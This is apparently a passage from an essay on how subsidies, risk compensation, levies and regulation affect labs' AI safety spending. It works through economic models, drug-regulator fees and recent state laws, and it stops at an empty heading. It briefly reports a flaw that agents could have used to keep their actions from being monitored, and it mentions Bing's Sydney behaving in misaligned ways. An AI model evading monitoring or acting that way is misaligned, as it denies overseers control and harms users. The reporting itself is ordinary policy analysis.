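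Taxes work the same way. Suppose a government taxes a lab $1 million and spends the money on safety research that the lab was already funding. The lab can cut its own contribution by $1 million, which leaves both its money for other purposes and the total amount of research unchanged. It chose that combination before the tax, so it chooses it again. Warr (1982) found that donors offset such transfers dollar for dollar until their own giving reaches zero. He also identified a way to avoid this, which is to change what donors gain from giving one more dollar.

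A foundation's gift is different, because the money doesn't come from the lab. The gift in effect makes the lab richer, and the lab will spend part of its new wealth on safety. For example, a lab with $10 billion that devotes 10 per cent of its resources to safety, including any extra resources, spends $1 billion on safety. If a foundation now supplies $100 million of the same safety work, the lab can act as though it had $10.1 billion, of which it wants $1.01 billion to go to safety. The foundation has covered $100 million, so the lab spends $910 million. The lab has cut its own spending by 90 cents for each outside dollar, so c is 0.9, and total safety work has risen by $10 million.

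The lab keeps cutting its own safety spending as the gift grows, until it spends nothing when the gift reaches about $1.11 billion. Each outside dollar beyond that adds a full dollar to total safety spending.

Displacement is worse if several labs pay for research they all share. When n identical labs each devote a fraction a of any extra resources to safety, and all of them are still contributing, an outside dollar adds

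a / (a + n(1 − a)).

With a = 0.1 and one lab, this is 10 cents. With five labs it is about 2 cents, because all five cut their contributions in response to the same gift.

Such figures depend on strong assumptions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* describes the standard model, in which a contributor cares about its own consumption and the total amount of the public good, but not about who supplies it. A lab may well care who does the research, because it earns a reputation from its own work and learns things it can keep from rivals. The result also holds only if everyone already contributes. Defenders of subsidy have in mind the case where labs spend nothing on a problem and so have nothing to withdraw.

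Neutrality also depends on less obvious assumptions. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* finds that it fails if contributors consider how their contributions affect the relative prices of other goods, as very large buyers might. Barbieri and Malueg show that if contributors have private information, such as how much each values the good, displacement can be less than, equal to, or more than one for one. In a laboratory test of Warr's theorem, *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, transfers between players left total contributions unchanged, although individual players adjusted less than the theory predicts. Economists have also measured displacement outside the laboratory, in fields with longer records than AI safety.

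### Giving safety away or lowering its price

Warr's remark about incentives suggests that how outsiders pay may matter as much as how much they pay. They can give the lab a set amount of finished safety work for free (in-kind provision), or they can lower what the lab pays for each additional unit (a price subsidy). A model that Nikita Tsoy published in October 2026 makes the difference easy to calculate.

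Tsoy describes a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Both the provider and the firms can pay for safety training. A firm that buys k units, when others have already supplied g, faces a combined cost from accidents and training of

bA / (k + g)^β + λk.

Here b is the extra cost that a shortage of safety training imposes on the firm for each unit it produces, and A is how strongly the firm's profits respond to such costs. The exponent β, which is greater than zero, measures how quickly additional training reduces accidents. The price of one unit of training is λ. The firm keeps buying until the next unit saves it exactly what the unit costs, which gives

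k = max(0, k_m − g), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

So k_m is the total amount of safety the firm wants, whoever supplies it. The firm buys enough to bring the total up to k_m, and buys nothing if others have already provided more.

In Tsoy's paper, g comes from the model's provider, and the paper has no outside donor. Tsoy does not extend the model by replacing the firm with a lab and the provider with a donor.

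Suppose β = 1 and bA/λ = 100. Then k_m is the square root of 100, so the lab buys 10 units without help. If a donor supplies 6 free, the lab buys 4 and the total is still 10. If the donor supplies 15, the lab buys none and the total rises by 5. Now suppose the donor instead pays half the price of every unit. With λ halved, bA/λ becomes 200, and the lab buys about 14.1 units. The donor's half of the bill equals the original price of about 7.1 units.

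| Subsidy | Total safety | Lab pays | Donor pays | Added per unit of donor money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 | – |
| 6 units free | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 units free | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0.33 |
| Half the price of every unit | 14.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.59 |
| Half the price of units beyond 10 | 14.1 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 2 |

The half-price offer achieves nearly as much as the 15 free units for less than half the money, because the lab still pays for part of each unit. Some crowding out remains, since the lab's own spending falls from 10 to about 7.1. An offer that applies only to units beyond the tenth eliminates crowding out, and the lab then spends more than before. But to make that offer, the donor would have to know that the lab had planned to buy 10. A lab that expected the offer could plan to buy only 5, or call ordinary product testing "safety" to collect more. Free provision is easier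 to administer because the donor knows what it has supplied.

The advantage of a price subsidy also depends on β. If β were 3 and the lab still started from 10 units, halving the price would raise the total to only about 11.9 and cost the donor about 5.9. At that β, safety training reduces accidents so quickly that the lab soon has as much as it wants, even at a low price.

The same formula can express the argument about incidents. If a breach convinces a lab that it will lose twice as much from poor safety, b doubles. In the example, this raises k_m from 10 to about 14.1, the same as halving the price, but without any donor spending. If 6 free units prevented the breach and b did not change, the total would stay at 10. But the calculation leaves out any damage the breach does to other people.

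### Who buys the last unit

Tsoy's analysis of subsidies implies that they should lower the price for whoever buys the last unit of safety. As long as firms add to the provider's safety work, their demand determines the total, so subsidizing the firms raises it, while subsidizing the provider only changes who does the work. Once the provider does so much that the firms buy nothing, subsidizing the provider raises the total.

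The provider may still underinvest, because the fees it negotiates recover only part of what its training is worth to the firms. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, the provider captures half of the gains, and ρ, which measures how well its training carries over to the firms' products, is 0.5. As long as the firms are still adding training of their own, the provider then supplies a quarter of the amount that would maximise the industry's profits. This shortfall wastes money through duplicated training, but it doesn't reduce safety, because the firms make up the difference. A donor who covered the shortfall would therefore mainly save the industry money. The firms, by contrast, generally buy more safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because they compete and each hopes to gain on its rivals.

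The contrast between free provision and a lower price depends mostly on two assumptions, that the harms are everyday errors and that k_m is large. Tsoy's model covers errors such as bad legal advice and excludes catastrophic risk. A lab bears much of the cost of everyday errors, so k_m may be large. For a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, k_m might be close to zero, which can change the ranking. If k_m were 1, providing 6 free units would add 5, or 0.83 for each unit the donor paid for. Halving the price would add only about 0.4 units, or 0.59 for each unit of the donor's money. Lowering the price works well for safety work that labs already want, but donors may have to provide it free when labs barely want it.

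The other assumption is that a donor's work and a lab's own are perfect substitutes, so that a unit of one replaces a unit of the other. But outside work can make the lab's own work more necessary. The non-profit evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. The review gave OpenAI flaws to fix, so c may well have been negative in that case. A separate objection to subsidy is that a lab that feels safer may take more risk, even where c is zero or negative.

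## The case that cheaper safety leads labs to take more risk

A subsidy can raise total safety work by its full amount and still leave the public no safer if labs respond by building or releasing more dangerous systems. This response is called risk compensation, and unlike crowding out, it can happen even when a lab spends as much on safety as before. The EA Forum essay *notes on risk compensation* traces the idea to the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

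### The safety-performance tradeoff

In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled how competing companies respond to a safety breakthrough. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, introduces the model in its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* with a hypothetical case. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and they share the method with every company and government. Yet some years later, the systems that companies release are just as risky as before.

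In this explanation, every lab must trade safety against performance, and better performance gives it an edge over its rivals. It keeps improving performance until the added risk of disaster from the next improvement would cancel out the competitive gain.

A safety advance lowers the risk at each level of performance. Suppose a system that scores 50 for performance used to carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster, one that scores 60 carried a 20 per cent risk, and the advance halves both. A lab that stays at 50 now runs a 5 per cent risk. But moving to 60 now adds 5 percentage points of risk instead of 10. If that makes the move worthwhile, the lab goes to 60, where the risk is 10 per cent, the same as it faced at 50 before the advance. Its rivals do the same, so no lab gains an advantage. If the labs had moved only part of the way, the public would have kept some of the benefit.

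A safety advance keeps its full benefit when labs are already at their performance limit, the point beyond which further performance is prohibitively expensive. In the example, labs that couldn't get past 50 would stay there, and the risk would fall to 5 per cent. Modeling Cooperation, which built the web app with Trager, concludes that safety advances may help most when labs care little about safety, because those labs have already reached the limit. Labs that care somewhat are holding back, so a small advance may just encourage them to hold back less. For them, only an advance large enough to take them to the limit is sure to reduce the risk.

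The limit may also move, because a safety advance could make researchers more likely to develop better-performing technology. The model leaves out this possibility. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case, though probably less than when labs are far from the limit.

In some versions of the model, a safety advance even makes a disaster more likely. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on two restrictive assumptions, that the advance works at every level of performance and that a particular mathematical formula determines who wins the competition.

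### How far labs are holding back

Risk compensation doesn't require competition. The EA Forum essay describes a single lab that chooses how capable to make its AI after outsiders have done an amount S of safety work. If all goes well, the lab gets C + k, where C is the AI's capability, measured by its value to the lab, and k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It gets nothing in a catastrophe. The probability of avoiding one is e^(−C/S), so the lab maximises

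e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

The lab's best choice of capability is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is smaller than k. If the lab builds AI, the probability of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)). When k is zero, this is about 37 per cent however much safety work outsiders do, because the lab raises capability in proportion. When k is positive, which the essay presents as more typical, more safety work makes survival less likely.

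That result depends on the lab always gaining from more capability. With k set at 1, the table compares such a lab with one that gains nothing beyond C = 3.

| Outside safety work (S) | Capability, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | Capability, ceiling of 3 | Survival, ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
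| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

With a ceiling, safety work first increases the danger, by making the lab willing to build AI at all, and then reduces it. Aviation was similar. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once flying became popular, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash, since airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. Racing drivers, by contrast, can often win by going slightly faster, which may be why the evidence for risk compensation is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series.

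Despite these figures, the essay concludes that compensation is probably only partial in most cases. Many activities cannot increase much further, and people take time to respond, so at least for a while the system is safer and nobody yet uses it more dangerously. Funders can also choose work that is harder to offset. If a method makes a moderately capable system safer but not the more dangerous one the lab had been afraid to build, the lab has no new reason to build the dangerous one.

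*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between states, similarly concludes that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer.

This argument depends heavily on whether fear of disaster is holding labs back. One commenter on the essay doubted that it was, and thought the world might pursue AI at nearly full speed until it succeeded or failed. In that case, safety work would help without encouraging labs to take more risk. The essay's author largely agreed about the present but expected more restraint as AI became more dangerous.

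By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused work on new models over safety, so there was clearly some restraint. A donor who paid for better safeguards might now shorten such a pause. This would be risk compensation, but it would leave the public worse off only if releasing the model earlier added more danger than the safeguards removed.

The commenter also pointed out that much safety work helps people agree on how dangerous AI is. The greatest danger may come from one developer who underestimates the risk and goes ahead while the others hold back. Research that corrects that mistake makes restraint more likely, so it works against risk compensation.

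### Cheaper compute

Some subsidies don't pay for safety directly but make computing power cheaper, in the hope that labs will use some of it for safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. If a lab spends X units on safety and Y on performance, its performance p and safety s are

p = B × Y^β

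s = A × X^α × p^(−θ).

The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, while A and B measure how productive the lab is at each. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. The odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster are s, so s = 4 means an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one. In the main version of the model, each lab can cause a disaster independently, and the public is safe only if none does.

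A lab's chance of winning the race equals its share of the labs' total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every lab suffers a loss. Greater safety therefore makes the winner more likely to receive the prize, but it doesn't improve a lab's chance of winning.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A / B^θ) × X^α × Y^(−θβ).

If a lab multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of safety are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). The odds improve only if θ is less than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that α/β is 1, and the lab doubles all its compute. If θ is 0.5, the odds of safety are multiplied by 2^0.25, or about 1.19. If θ is 1.5, they are multiplied by 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84. A lab that started with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster would end up with about 83 per cent in the first case and 77 per cent in the second.

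This calculation assumes a fixed division of compute between safety and performance, but Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical labs can choose the division. Making compute cheaper for all of them raises safety only if θ is below α/β. Above that, a higher price would make the public safer, because labs would do less safety work but also cut performance, and the second effect would be larger.

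A lab can use discounted chips for either safety or performance, so a funder who wants more safety tests may instead pay for a more capable system.

A gift of safety knowledge is different, because it helps only with safety. Jensen and colleagues don't examine such a gift, but their equations can represent it as a rise in A. Suppose two identical labs compete for a prize worth 1, a disaster costs each of them 0.5, and a unit of compute costs 0.1. Let B be 1 and let α, β and θ all be 0.5. If outside research raises A from about 4.2 to 13.4, each lab cuts its safety compute from 0.64 units to 0.41 and raises its performance compute from 0.48 to 0.81. The outside research thus displaces some of the labs' own safety work and also leads them to take more risk. The probability of avoiding disaster still rises from 64 to 81 per cent, but it would have reached 86 per cent if the labs had not responded.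 Their response cancels a little under a quarter of the potential gain.

Nobody has measured θ for the dangers that matter most. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, which suggests that cheap compute might not hurt safety. But that study concerned chatbots far less capable than today's systems. Jensen and colleagues also solved their model by computer for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held for every combination they tried, which is not a mathematical proof.

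### Subsidizing one lab

A large enough discount for a single lab can make the probability of avoiding disaster as high as the funder likes. The lab's rivals can no longer compete, so it can focus less on performance and spend its discounted compute on safety. This assumes that the prize doesn't depend on how well the winner's system performs. If the lab also wants a better system for its own sake, even an enormous subsidy may not reduce the risk as far as the funder wants.

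Smaller discounts can make a disaster more likely. They let the favoured lab improve its performance without giving it an unbeatable lead, and a rival that falls slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. A foundation is much more likely to give a lab a small lead than an unbeatable one. Coefficient Giving's entire commitments for 2026, a little over $1 billion, would hardly put any leading lab beyond its rivals' reach.

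Choosing which lab to subsidize is also difficult. Jensen and colleagues tested a subsidy that halves the price of compute for one of two labs, one of which gets more performance from each unit of compute. When θ is fairly high, helping the stronger lab is better, because a wider lead relieves some of the pressure on it. When θ is higher still, helping neither is best. When θ is low and either lab can cause a disaster, helping the weaker lab is better, because a lab that falls far behind is more tempted to neglect safety.

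In the model, a funder should choose the more cautious lab if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the labs' beliefs are closer together, subsidizing the cautious lab often reduces safety. The less cautious lab responds to its disadvantage by cutting corners, and the cautious lab may not be able to make up for that. If the funder helps the less cautious lab instead, that lab feels less pressure to race, while the cautious one gives up less safety to compete.

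An experiment offers some support for the idea that falling behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), more than 300 people raced in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step by choosing safe development, or one and a half steps, with a higher immediate payoff, by choosing unsafe development. Unsafe choices increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

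Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, and players were more likely to choose it after their opponent did. However, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and the effect of a player's position was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for the player's first choice.

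If people take more risks when the danger is smaller, players should have chosen the unsafe option more often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent than when it was 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han hypothesised this but found no significant difference. This is weak evidence against strong risk compensation, though a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

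*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary by one of the paper's authors, concludes that changing the price of compute is not an especially promising way to improve safety. It suggests that a discount for labs that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

### Safety work during a race

In Gan's model of three racing labs, raising every lab's safety share to 25 per cent of its compute lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 per cent, partly because the labs speed up. They move compute from serving customers to capability research, raising its share from 50 to 75 per cent, which is all the compute not reserved for safety. If the labs also faced a common limit on the speed of research, the probability would be 4.1 per cent.

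These scenario figures are for a mandate rather than a subsidy. The labs in the model also lose nothing when they take compute away from customers. Real labs need the revenue from those customers, so they might speed up less.

Gan also models something closer to a research grant, which makes safety research more productive without requiring labs to do more of it. If each month of safety research yields 25 per cent more knowledge and the labs don't change their speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their compute, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tests, the labs' response cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. Risk compensation is substantial in this model but far from complete, and most of the remaining danger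 comes from the race itself.

The limit that performs so well is also extreme. With 5 per cent of compute going to safety, it cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent and lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. If the labs could accept a delay of no more than 12 months, the best common limit would leave the probability of catastrophe at 47 per cent, which is not much better than under the safety mandate.

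Outside safety work may even help labs slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate that the firms don't control. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

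The firms may race at full speed or pace themselves. A firm that paces itself pauses when it is too far above the threshold and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk either pattern can be stable, and at high risk only pacing is. Faster safety progress makes pacing possible in more circumstances and racing possible in fewer.

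One reason is that faster safety progress makes a pause shorter. Suppose a firm is ahead of the safety threshold by six months of full-speed development. If safety advances at a quarter of that speed, the firm must wait 24 months for it to catch up, but if safety advances at half that speed, the wait is only 12 months. Firms that stay at the threshold can also build faster when safety improves faster, but they run no risk by doing so.

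The same model allows for risk compensation, depending on how a subsidy improves safety. A subsidy that raises the threshold faster favours pacing, but one that makes a disaster less likely when firms are above the threshold favours racing, because they have less to fear. For example, better emergency controls for poorly understood systems might encourage firms to build such systems, while a better understanding of the systems might make it worth waiting.

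Faster safety progress doesn't guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that stops pacing itself can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Gan's model, labs cannot respond to each other during the race, because each chooses one research share and keeps it throughout.

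### Uneven adoption

Another, informal argument against subsidy is that outside researchers can show that a safeguard is necessary but cannot make a lab adopt it. Cautious labs adopt it and slow down, because the safeguard uses compute and a failed test can mean a long search for the fault followed by retraining. Reckless labs ignore it. They get ahead, attract more investment and use their better AI to speed up their own research, until the cautious labs no longer matter. On this view, safety research without regulation helps the most careless lab take the lead, so donors should give more to lobbying and policy work.

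The argument applies mainly to safeguards with a high running cost. If a safeguard takes 20 per cent of a lab's compute, a lab that adopts it alone is at a serious disadvantage. Research that reduces this share to 5 per cent shrinks the disadvantage and makes other labs more likely to adopt the safeguard too. The danger therefore comes from research that discovers expensive new safeguards, and making known safeguards cheaper should reduce it.

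Cautious labs may keep up anyway. Proponents of the argument acknowledge that the leading labs have had similar capabilities despite different attitudes to safety. Investors don't always punish caution either. Anthropic's shares rose the day it announced its training delay.

Gan's model suggests that a cautious lab can reduce the danger even if it drops out of the race. When one of the model's three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is only 27 per cent of the reduction the same restraint would achieve if it applied to all three. The rivals' response also depends on the value of the prize, and if the prize is small enough, they may speed up when another lab slows slightly. The model doesn't include the investment that a reckless leader might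 attract, which is central to the argument about uneven adoption.

### Earlier deployment

Safety research might also lead companies to release systems earlier, while they are still too dangerous. A company has two selfish reasons to hold back a dangerous system. Customers won't buy a cleaning robot that occasionally kills a child, and the company's leaders don't want to die in a catastrophe. Safety research weakens both reasons and may leave a system in what Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley", where the remaining risk is acceptable to the company but not to everyone else.

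Suppose a lab would earn $50 billion from releasing a system and lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe. It will release the system if the probability of catastrophe is below 5 per cent. Suppose the public as a whole would gain $100 billion from the release and lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe. It should want the release only if the probability is below 1 per cent.

At a probability of 8 per cent, the lab does not release the system. If a donor pays for research that reduces the probability to 3 per cent, the lab releases it, and the public bears an expected loss of $300 billion for a benefit of $100 billion. If the research reduces the probability to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is only $50 billion and the release is worthwhile. The donor's money therefore does harm if the research makes the system safe enough for the lab to release but not safe enough for the public to benefit. Guest and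 colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous during training, so the same problem can arise when a lab decides whether to train it.

The lab may also misjudge the risk. Outside research might correct the obvious faults of today's systems with methods that fail on more capable ones, creating a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which behaved in strikingly misaligned ways when it was released in 2023. They think Microsoft could have used existing methods to make the faults less blatant, but that the world may have been better off because it didn't. The episode made more people aware of the problem without doing much harm. This resembles the argument that fewer incidents lead to a weaker response, but a false sense of security can also affect the lab's own decision to release its next system.

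How serious this is depends on how AI systems fail. If they become dangerous gradually, each safety improvement reduces the harm somewhat, even if a lab releases a system too early. If they seem safe until a new ability suddenly makes them dangerous, research that fixes their everyday faults may help a company earn money and gain confidence until then. Such research would be especially harmful if the underlying problem were very hard, because it would speed up release without bringing a solution much closer.

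But the argument assumes the lab would otherwise wait. If competition would have led it to release the system at an 8 per cent risk anyway, research that reduces the risk to 3 per cent is a benefit. Some safety work also delays release, for instance when outside testers find a flaw the lab had missed. Since it is easier to stop a research programme than to start one, a funder who is unsure whether the work does more good than harm has a reason to keep it going.

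Guest and colleagues still expect public and philanthropic support for alignment to be highly beneficial if funders and governments take precautions. To deal with the dangerous valley, they suggest licensing rules that would let a regulator block a release whose risk is acceptable to the lab but not to society.

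## The case for making labs pay or tying subsidy to conditions

A lab that needs a licence to release a system has to pay for whatever safety work the licence requires. Some people think labs should pay for safety work even when no licence requires it, citing the polluter-pays principle, which the OECD adopted for environmental policy in 1972. Under this principle, whoever creates a risk bears the cost of controlling it.

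One argument for making labs pay is that they and their shareholders keep the profits from AI, so it seems unfair for taxpayers and donors to cover the cost of making it safe. Another is that subsidy can make it profitable to build risky products that cost more than they are worth. Suppose customers will pay $100 million for a product that costs $80 million to build and another $40 million to make safe. A lab that had to pay for both would lose $20 million, so it wouldn't build the product. If a donor covers $30 million of the safety work, the lab earns $10 million, and society has spent $120 million on something worth $100 million.

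This assumes the lab can't sell an unsafe version. If it can, it earns $20 million by skipping the safety work, and the donor would have to pay the full $40 million to make the safe version equally profitable. A ban on the unsafe version would cost the donor nothing, though customers might then get no product.

The polluter-pays principle concerns only who pays, so a government could charge labs for safety tests and still have its own staff run them. Much of the case for outside safety work, including its independence and its benefit to several labs at once, therefore still holds when labs pay.

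### Advocacy before research

Making labs pay usually takes a law, so some people want donors to fund campaigns for legislation before they fund more research. The Counterfactual, a blog, argues that without legislation "every technical safety advance is effectively optional". It adds that film, advertising and election campaigns can absorb billions of dollars, but safety research can't because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, one of the main groups lobbying for safety, spent $310,000.

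According to the blog, legislation is lacking because Americans support AI rules but don't base their votes on them. In a spring 2026 poll, voters put AI near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the cost of living. Public concern has since grown. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails. The poll doesn't show how many would change their vote over the issue.

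Labs may use a safeguard even when no law specifically requires it, as Anthropic does with its classifiers. Whether advocacy should come before research depends partly on how often labs do this. Suppose researchers have an 80 per cent chance of getting a safeguard to work, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a law requiring it. If labs never adopt safeguards voluntarily, the chance that they end up using this one is 8 per cent. A campaign that raises the chance of a law to 20 per cent doubles that to 16 per cent, while research that raises the chance of success to 90 per cent increases it only to 9 per cent.

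But if labs voluntarily adopt half of the safeguards that work, the chance starts at 44 per cent. The same campaign raises it to 48 per cent, and the same research raises it to 49.5 per cent. The better investment also depends on what each improvement costs, which is hard to predict, particularly for a political campaign.

Defenders of research funding also point out that laws are slow to take effect, while labs can start using a published method within weeks. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which regulates the largest AI developers, in December 2025 and signed amendments to it in March 2026, but the act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

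Laws also depend on methods that somebody has to develop. The RAISE Act requires large developers to explain how they follow existing standards and how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. If nobody has a reliable test for deception, a lab can comply by describing an unreliable one. The Counterfactual itself proposes spending some of the money on hiring senior researchers away from labs, computing clusters for safety work, and billion-dollar prizes for solving technical problems.

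A national law also has limited power over foreign labs. It can cover those that do business in the country. For example, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the location of a developer's headquarters doesn't by itself determine whether the act applies. But a lab that stays out of the market can ignore the law. It can also ignore published safety research, but that research is at least free to use.

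### Standards, fines and liability

Governments can make labs pay for safety in several ways. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $20 million a year and prevents $100 million of expected harm to other people. A minimum standard would require the lab to use it. The regulator would have to know that the safeguard was worth requiring, and the lab would have no reason to do more than comply.

A fine gives the lab a financial reason to comply. If the safeguard costs $20 million and inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed $80 million before breaking the rule costs the lab more on average than complying.

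Liability makes a lab pay for the harm it causes. A lab that expects to pay $100 million in damages will spend $20 million to avoid them. It can switch to a cheaper safeguard if it finds one that prevents the same harm, so the regulator doesn't need to choose the safeguard. However, victims have to prove which company harmed them, and courts normally award damages only after the harm is done. Liability is weakest for catastrophes, because a lab can't pay out more than it is worth.

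A levy collects money from every lab to pay for public testing or research. If a lab owes the same amount however it behaves, the levy gives it no new reason to be careful. Charging labs more for more dangerous models would give them a reason, but someone would have to measure the danger.

The effect of a levy also depends on what it pays for. If it pays for work the lab already funds, Warr's neutrality result applies and total safety spending doesn't change. If it pays for research the lab would never have funded, most of the money adds to the total. For example, a $100 million levy on a lab that devotes 10 per cent of its resources to safety would add about $90 million, because the lab would have less money and would cut its own safety budget by $10 million.

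Levies can also lapse. From 1980 the United States taxed the oil and chemical industries to help clean up abandoned toxic waste sites. The taxes expired at the end of 1995, leaving general taxpayers to pay a growing share of the cost, and Congress restored the taxes only in 2021 and 2022.

### The fees that drug companies pay

A regulator can also charge companies for its own work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies since the early 1990s, when Congress wanted to shorten the wait for new medicines. In fiscal year 2026, a company paid about $4.68 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data. Companies also paid an annual fee of about $442,000 per product for most approved products. These fees bring in well over $1 billion a year and cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

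The fees that drug companies pay the FDA cover only the agency's review. The companies must also pay for the clinical trials, which usually cost much more. Under a similar system for AI, labs would pay for the tests of their models and then pay a regulator to check the results. When a safety institute tests a lab's model for free, the lab avoids part of both costs.

Critics of the fees worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Every five years, before Congress renews the fees, the FDA negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review applications. The FDA's main target is to decide on 90 per cent of standard applications within about ten months. Defenders reply that a company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and that patients benefit from getting good drugs sooner.

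There is evidence both for and against faster drug approval. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that year that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on pessimistic assumptions, they put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at about 56,000 years.

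Carpenter's result is about deadlines more than fees, and an AI regulator could charge labs without promising them quick decisions. It might still be more exposed to pressure than the FDA, because most of its money would come from a few companies.

### Laws that already put costs on labs

The European Union and California already have laws that make labs pay for some safety work. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could start imposing fines in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion.

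California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly give the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI. They must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

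New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. The bill text from the New York State Senate sets fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. It defines a large developer as one that has trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

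Neither state sets a minimum level of safety. A large developer writes its own plan, and New York can fine it for not following that plan, so a lab that promises little can comply cheaply. The fines are also small. If the state caught one violation in four, a $1 million fine would cost a lab $250,000 per violation on average. A lab that saved more than that by breaking its plan would come out ahead financially, though it might also fear the publicity.

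New York, however, will charge large developers for the cost of administering the act. The state will divide that cost among them "in pro rata shares", though the bill doesn't define how to calculate the shares. A developer that doesn't pay its share will be barred from developing, deploying or operating these models in the state.

That money pays for administering the law, not for safety research. New York is also setting up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems. The centre has $55 million in "donations and capital", according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). So although labs will fund the regulator, outsiders will fund at least some of the testing.

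California also passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, as saying that the industry should not "grade its own homework". But the laws regulate auditors without requiring labs to hire them. Labs may still have a reason to pay for an audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a court may consider an audit if somebody sues a company over harm from its AI, although the audit doesn't settle the case. Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027.

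The state laws may not last. The law firm DWT warns in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that they could be prime targets for the Trump administration, which has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

### The White House Accord

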